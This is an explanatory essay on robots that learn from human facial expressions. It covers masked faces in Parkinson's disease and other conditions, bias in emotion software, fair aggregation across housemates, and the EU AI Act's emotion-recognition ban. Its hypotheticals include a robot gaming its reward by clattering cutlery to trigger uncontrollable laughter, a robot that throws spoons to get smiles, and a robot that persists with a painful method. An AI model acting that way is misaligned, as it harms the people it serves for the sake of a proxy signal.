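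Autism may not be the main reason that some autistic people show less emotion on their faces. Many also have alexithymia, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed emotional videos to autistic and non-autistic children. Across both groups, alexithymic traits, but not autistic traits, were associated with how much the children's faces expressed. Each group had only 17 children, but Trevisan later found a similar pattern for unpleasant expressions in another study of children.

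Alexithymia is less of an obstacle for a robot than for a psychologist. An owner who can't say whether she is irritated or sad may have no trouble saying that the plate is upside down, so the robot could ask her about the plate.

### When feelings and faces come apart in other ways

Some people with schizophrenia have what psychiatrists call blunted affect, which includes an unusually still face that can be mistaken for a lack of feeling. In an experiment published in 1993, Ann Kring and her colleagues showed emotional films to patients and healthy people. The patients reported feeling at least as much emotion as the healthy people but expressed less of it. Some antipsychotic drugs can also cause stiffness like that of Parkinson's disease, so a patient's face may become stiller after she starts treatment, even if her feelings have not changed.

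Depression is different because it can reduce pleasure itself. A depressed owner may see that the robot has loaded the rack perfectly and feel nothing about it. Her face would reflect her feelings accurately, but the robot would be wrong to conclude that she didn't approve. Some evidence suggests that expressions decline too. Among undergraduates in Trevisan's third study, higher scores for depression and alexithymia went with less spontaneous expression while they watched emotional videos or told stories about their lives. The students' scores came from questionnaires, so the results may not apply to people with severe depression.

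Pseudobulbar affect causes sudden outbursts of laughing or crying that a person can't control. The outbursts may not match her feelings at all, or may be far stronger than the feeling behind them. The condition can follow a stroke or brain injury, and also occurs in diseases such as multiple sclerosis and motor neurone disease. Doctors attribute it to damage in the brain pathways that regulate emotional expression.

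If these outbursts were unrelated to the robot's actions, they would only slow its learning. But minor events can set them off, including things the robot does. Suppose the clatter of cutlery makes an owner laugh uncontrollably, which she finds exhausting and humiliating. A robot that receives +1 for laughter would learn to clatter the cutlery as often as possible, and she might be laughing too hard to tell it to stop.

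### What observers make of a still face

People tend to treat a still face as a sign of character. *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, a 2026 review, reports that observers see people with masked faces as cold, detached or cognitively impaired, and take a lack of smiling as a sign of depression. Clinical training does not seem to prevent this. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* reports that both peers and clinicians perceive people with more severe masking as more depressed, apathetic, anxious or bored, whatever they are really like.

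Depression and apathy are common in Parkinson's disease, so these observers will sometimes be right. But they would reach the same conclusion about a cheerful patient. According to *Emergence and evolution of social self-management of Parkinson's disease*, they also judge masked faces more harshly in women than in men, because people expect women to be more expressive.

Keating and Cook conclude in *Facial expression production and recognition in autism spectrum disorders* that non-autistic people have trouble recognising autistic people's expressions, and vice versa. However, in one very small study that Trevisan reviews, observers found autistic people's posed expressions more awkward but easier to recognise, perhaps because the participants had exaggerated them.

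A program trained on observers' labels could learn to repeat their mistake of calling a masked face bored or sad. Adding more patients to the training data would make the program repeat that mistake more consistently, unless the labels came from the patients themselves.

### How well does software handle these faces?

Recent research on software and masked faces has focused on diagnosis. One program distinguished people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for an expert's assessment of masking, according to *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* (2026). A more recent model reached 87.9%. These results are useful to doctors, but they don't show that software can tell whether a patient is pleased.

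In *Changes in facial expressions can distinguish Parkinson's disease via Bayesian inference*, Mouse, Gong and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 patients and 18 healthy people as they spoke set syllables. They then predicted who had the disease using measurements from FaceReader, the program Shepelenko and colleagues used to estimate valence. To the extent that these measurements reveal Parkinson's disease, two people with the same feelings can get different scores because one of them is ill.

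There is also little evidence from software on autistic people's spontaneous expressions. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments in ASD* found only seven studies that had used newer technology to examine them. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two commercial tools on 200 photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. Both tools correctly identified the sex of men with the syndrome only 85% of the time, and the study also found that age estimates for people with the syndrome were too low. It did not test expressions, but a system that misjudges features as basic as sex and age needs separate testing before anyone trusts it to read expressions, which are subtler.

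Even if a condition reduced a person's smiles by the same proportion whether or not she approved, software errors would weaken the evidence from her face more than the evidence from a more expressive face. Suppose one owner smiles at 30% of the placements she approves of and 10% of the others, while an owner with a masked face smiles at 3% and 1%. A smile has a likelihood ratio of 3 for both owners. Suppose the software then mistakenly detects a smile in 4% of the cases where there is none, perhaps because the owner is talking.

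| | Expressive owner | Owner with a masked face |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a smile when she approves | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Software reports a smile when she disapproves | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a reported smile | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance that she approves, starting from 50% | 71% | 58% |

The software makes the same kind of error equally often for both owners, but most of the smiles it reports for the second owner never happened. More sensitive software might find her fainter smiles, but it could also report more false ones.

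### Robots in care

A robot that helps people wash, eat or move around will encounter people with these conditions more often than one sold to the general public. In the United States, Parkinson's disease affects about 1 in 180 people in their sixties and about 1 in 34 of those over 85. The proportion is probably higher among people who need daily help, since the disease is one reason they need it.

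Dementia can also make a face less expressive. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, 19 of 24 people with Parkinson's disease and 14 of 24 with Alzheimer's disease fell in the less expressive part of the sample, compared with 6 of 24 healthy people. The exact numbers are uncertain because the raters' agreement was barely better than chance. But some healthy people were in the less expressive group too, so an unexpressive face does not imply an illness.

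Suppose a care robot tries two ways of helping a woman with Parkinson's disease to eat, and one hurts her jaw. Facial masking reduces grimaces as well as smiles, so her face may look much the same with both methods. If the robot treats the absence of a frown as acceptance, it will have no reason to stop using the painful one.

Her medication could also mislead the robot. Parkinson's drugs can wear off between doses, and her face may move less when they do. If the robot always serves breakfast before her first dose takes effect and lunch when the drugs are working well, it might conclude that she prefers lunch.

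Listening to her voice or watching her posture might help, but the disease can also affect the muscles of the voice and trunk, so these signals may weaken along with her facial expressions. Asking her directly is safer if she has enough time to answer and a way to answer that suits her, such as a word, a large button or a squeeze of the hand. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand the question, so the robot may need a human carer who knows what that person does when something is wrong.

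## Whose approval counts when a robot learns from several faces?

A household robot usually serves more than one person, and those people may want different things from it. Suppose Ruth, Tom and Joan share a house, and their robot can carry dirty dishes to the kitchen through the living room (route X) or through the hall (route Y). Ruth prefers X, while Tom and Joan prefer Y. Software scores each person's reaction from −1 for a strong frown to +1 for a strong smile, and the robot adds up the scores.

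Ruth has an expressive face, so her smile at route X scores +1.0. Tom and Joan frown at it, but their faces move much less and score only −0.3 each. The total for route X is

1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = +0.4

Route Y gets −0.4 because everyone's reaction is reversed. The robot therefore chooses X, although two of the three people prefer Y. Averaging the scores would lead to the same choice. It would take four people like Tom to outvote Ruth.

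The gap between Ruth and her housemates is invented, but Kavanagh and colleagues analysed video calls and found that some people habitually move their faces much more than others. Ruth's bigger smile is therefore weak evidence that she cares more about the route than Tom does.

Cui and colleagues averaged faces in this way when they pooled 14 viewers' reactions to the robot arm that sorted rubbish. Averaging probably did little harm there, because every viewer earned money from the same cans and had a reason to want the same result, whereas housemates have no such shared payout.

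### Correcting for quiet faces

An engineer could divide each person's score by the usual strength of that person's reactions. Ruth's +1.0 stays the same, Tom's and Joan's −0.3 become −1.0 each, and the total for route X is −1.0. The robot now chooses Y, as the majority wants.

However, dividing by a small number also magnifies the camera's errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for every face. Scaling leaves this at 0.2 for Ruth but raises it to 0.67 for Tom and Joan. If the robot sees each person react to route X once, it will wrongly conclude that the group likes the route about 15% of the time. If Joan's face moved at a strength of only 0.05, the robot would be wrong about 40% of the time, because errors in reading Joan would make up most of the total. More observations would help if the errors were independent, but not if the hall light always reflected off her glasses.

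The usual statistical remedy is to weight each measurement in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so that noisier ones count less. Ruth would then have about 11 times the weight of Tom or Joan, and route X would win by more than it did originally. This method makes sense when people are reacting to the same fact, such as whether the robot has spilled something, but not when they disagree about what the robot should do, because Joan shouldn't have less say in her own house just because she is hard to film.

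Scaling also can't recover a reaction the software has missed. According to research Shepelenko and colleagues review, programs often miss weak movements in natural conditions and report too many faces as neutral. If the software scores Tom's and Joan's small frowns as 0, dividing by 0.3 still gives 0.

The table shows how each method would score route X.

| Method | Ruth | Tom | Joan | Total | Choice |
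|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 | X |
| Subtract each person's neutral face first | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 | X |
| Divide by each person's usual strength | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | Y |
| Divide, then give noisy faces less weight | +11 | −1 | −1 | +9 | X |
| Divide, but the software misses weak frowns | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | X |

Subtracting a neutral baseline changes nothing here because the scores already measure movement away from each person's resting face. If Joan's brows were naturally low and the software read her resting face as −0.2, a baseline would correct her scores, but the robot would still make the same choice because the error lowers her score for both routes equally. A baseline matters more when the robot compares something Joan watches with something she doesn't, since without one her resting face would make everything she watches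 seem worse.

### What if Ruth really does care more?

Suppose Ruth uses a wheelchair, and the robot blocks her way whenever it takes the hall. Tom and Joan prefer that it take the hall only because it is noisy in the living room. Many people would say Ruth's preference should win, but scaling gives each person's reaction the same size, so Tom and Joan outvote her.

Adding the original scores would give the right answer here, but only by luck. If Tom were the wheelchair user, his strongest frown might still count for less than Ruth's mild smile.

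Scaling would work better if it compared each reaction with the same person's reactions to many other events. If Ruth reacted twice as strongly to a blocked hall as she usually does, her score would be +2 and would balance the other two. This preserves differences in the strength of one person's reactions but still assumes that everybody's usual reaction matters equally. A lodger who cares little about anything the robot does would have as much influence as somebody who depends on it to get through the day. Economists have long argued over whether anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and measuring facial reactions doesn't settle the question.

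People may also change their expressions to get their way. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a robot adapts to reactions may manipulate it, and they worry about a hospital robot that has to move through busy corridors without disrupting people. If a robot adds up raw scores, anyone who doubles the strength of her expressions doubles her influence. Scaling her scores cancels this if she exaggerates every expression, but not if she exaggerates only for the decisions she most wants to win.

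### Who has to do the extra work?

The robot could learn a separate model of each person's face. Cui and colleagues expect personal models to work better than a shared one, and suggest that they might protect people whom the original training data served badly. But each model needs examples in which that person's opinion is already known, and a weekend guest would not give enough answers to train one. Less expressive faces require more examples. As with the reserved teacher, the robot might need several times as many answers from Tom as from Ruth to get an equally good model.

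Even an accurate personal model may show only that a person's face reveals very little, as might be the case for someone with Parkinson's disease. The robot then needs another way to learn what that person wants, such as a button.

Suppose Tom and Joan can press a button to give route X a score of −1, while Ruth's face gives it +1 on every trip. If Tom and Joan each press on 40% of trips, their scores add up to an average of −0.8 per trip, so route X's total is still positive. To make it negative, they must each press on more than half of all trips, while Ruth doesn't have to do anything. Tom and Joan will probably stop first, because people tire of pressing buttons.

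The robot would treat the three people more fairly if it ignored their faces when choosing a route and asked everyone the same question equally often. Ruth would no longer be able to teach it without effort. The robot could still use faces to decide when to ask, but it would then have to ask everyone, because if it asked only the person who had reacted, it would mostly ask Ruth.

Giving each person one vote would also ignore how much the blocked hall matters to Ruth. The robot could ask people how strongly they feel, but they can exaggerate in words as well as with their faces. They could at least explain their reasons, and Tom might change his mind if he learned that the robot was blocking Ruth's wheelchair.

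### Software that misreads some people more than others

Two people can make the same facial movement and still have unequal influence on the robot if the software reads one of them less accurately. A 2025 audit by Khan and Stinson provides evidence that this accuracy varies with race. It found both smiling and neutral faces among those that software had labelled negative, as the table shows. The last column gives the remaining faces, the only ones that could have had a visibly negative expression.

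| Race as judged by observers | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

When the software gave a Black person a negative label, the person was smiling or neutral about 84% of the time, compared with 56% for a white person. The difference from white faces was statistically significant for neutral expressions in every group, but not for smiles on Latino faces.

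These are percentages of the faces with negative labels, so they don't show how often the software mislabels a smile. If the photographs included fewer scowling Black people than scowling white people, a larger share of the negative labels for Black people would be wrong even if the software treated every smile alike. Either way, a negative label is less reliable for some people than for others.

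Khan and Stinson suspect that unbalanced training data contributed to the errors. Only 4% of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones.

There is less evidence about age and sex, which this audit did not test. *See the Emotion* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from brain recordings, treats it as known that facial analysis is sensitive to gender, age and ethnicity, but does not measure these effects. Its data come mainly from people aged 18 to 35 and have no labels for race or culture, so researchers can't use them to check whether a program works equally well for different racial or cultural groups.

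Cui and colleagues similarly warn that their own system may behave unexpectedly with people who are under-represented in its training data, and that any one model may work better for some populations than for others. They trained theirs mostly on computer science students, so it could easily misread an 80-year-old.

Such errors change how much influence each teacher has. Suppose Ruth and Joan smile equally often and equally strongly, but the software reads Ruth perfectly and turns 30% of Joan's smiles into negative labels. Each of Ruth's smiles is then worth 1, while each of Joan's is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Joan's approval counts for less than half as much as Ruth's, although nobody decided that it should.

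Misread neutral faces could cause a different problem for a robot that chooses whom to serve. Suppose a canteen robot receives an average reward of +0.3 from one customer's face and −0.1 from another's, only because the software reads the second customer's neutral face as angry. The robot will learn to spend its time with the first customer. Subtracting each person's baseline would help, as long as the software makes the same mistake every time.

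### The European ban at work and in education

European law may forbid a robot to learn from the faces of workers or pupils who are teaching it. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes facial images.

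The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. They list shortcomings in reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their 2019 review. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cite that review in a footnote on doubts about accuracy.

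The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this ban. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the ban's wording unchanged.

The ban depends on the difference between detecting a facial movement and inferring an emotion from it. According to the European Commission, software that counts a newsreader's smiles is not recognising emotion, but software that concludes she is happy is. A robot that uses the DQN-TAMER table clearly infers emotions, because it labels a face "happiness" before assigning the reward.

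A manufacturer might reply that its robot infers approval, which is a judgement and not an emotion. This distinction is important for a robot's learning but probably wouldn't protect the manufacturer. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement. In its guidelines, the Commission says that the term should be interpreted broadly and that companies can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

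It is less clear how the law would apply to a robot that gives itself +1 whenever a worker's lip corners rise, without labelling her state. A regulator could reasonably treat the reward as an inference about her state, because there is little reason to reward smiles unless they indicate that she is pleased. The designer could reply that the software detects only a smile, but if that argument succeeded, the law would permit the robot that throws spoons to get smiles and forbid one that carefully estimated whether anyone was satisfied.

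A robot that treats any sudden facial movement as a reason to check its own work has a stronger case for falling outside the ban, because it doesn't need to decide what the person feels. Even so, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* warns that emotions are hard to distinguish from other visible expressions, and that people can mistake signs of pain or fatigue for emotion. The ban doesn't cover pain and fatigue. Software that interprets a packer's lowered brows as tiredness may therefore be lawful, even though interpreting them as annoyance is not.

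### Which teachers may the robot learn from?

The Commission's definition of a workplace includes warehouses, shops and cars, and it covers contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. A warehouse robot that learned from packers' satisfied or angry faces would almost certainly fall under the ban.

The robot's owner could argue that nobody is assessing the packers. The Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the results are not shared with the personnel department and can't affect her job. The ban exists because employers have power over workers, and a robot that only adjusts its grip does not seem to use that power. But the Commission's example is about training a person, not a machine, and a manager could use the same recordings to identify workers who scowl at the new equipment.

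The safety exception covers threats to life and health, not to property. It might allow a robot with a dangerous blade to stop when a nearby worker looks frightened, if nothing less intrusive would work. It would not allow a robot to read faces to avoid breaking glasses. The employer also can't reuse data collected for safety, so the robot could not learn from the frightened face as a reward.

In education, the ban covers institutions at every level, including vocational schools and online courses. The Commission says that a language app may use emotion recognition when someone is learning independently, but not when a school requires pupils to use it. Gordon and colleagues built a robot tutor that learned partly from children's valence and engagement. Under the same rule, a family could use a robot like it at home, but a school could not require pupils to use it.

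Researchers can still study such robots, because the Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A manufacturer could therefore test a face-reading robot in its laboratory more easily than in a customer's warehouse.

Workers and pupils can still teach a robot by pressing buttons or typing comments, since neither requires software to infer emotions from biometric data. The way someone types counts as biometric data, however, so the robot should learn from what a worker writes, not how hard she types.

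Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. But since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. A restaurant could not tell people only that it was recording their reactions for research, as the taxi researchers did. Once customers know that the robot learns from their faces, some will probably start performing for it. Private individuals who use a robot at home don't have these duties, but its manufacturer does.

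The amendments also make it easier to check for unequal errors. Under the new Article 4a, more organisations can process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that artificial or anonymous data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article particularly emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A robot that learns from faces is such a system, because its actions affect the expressions it sees next.

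In some places, these rules would change whose approval a robot learns from. A restaurant robot could learn from diners' faces but not from waiters', so it might learn to block the route to the kitchen if that pleased diners. The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover care robots, but it requires safeguards to keep them from screening employees. A nursing home robot could therefore read the faces of residents, many of whom may have conditions that make their faces hard to read. The carers who know what those residents want would have to tell the robot some other way.
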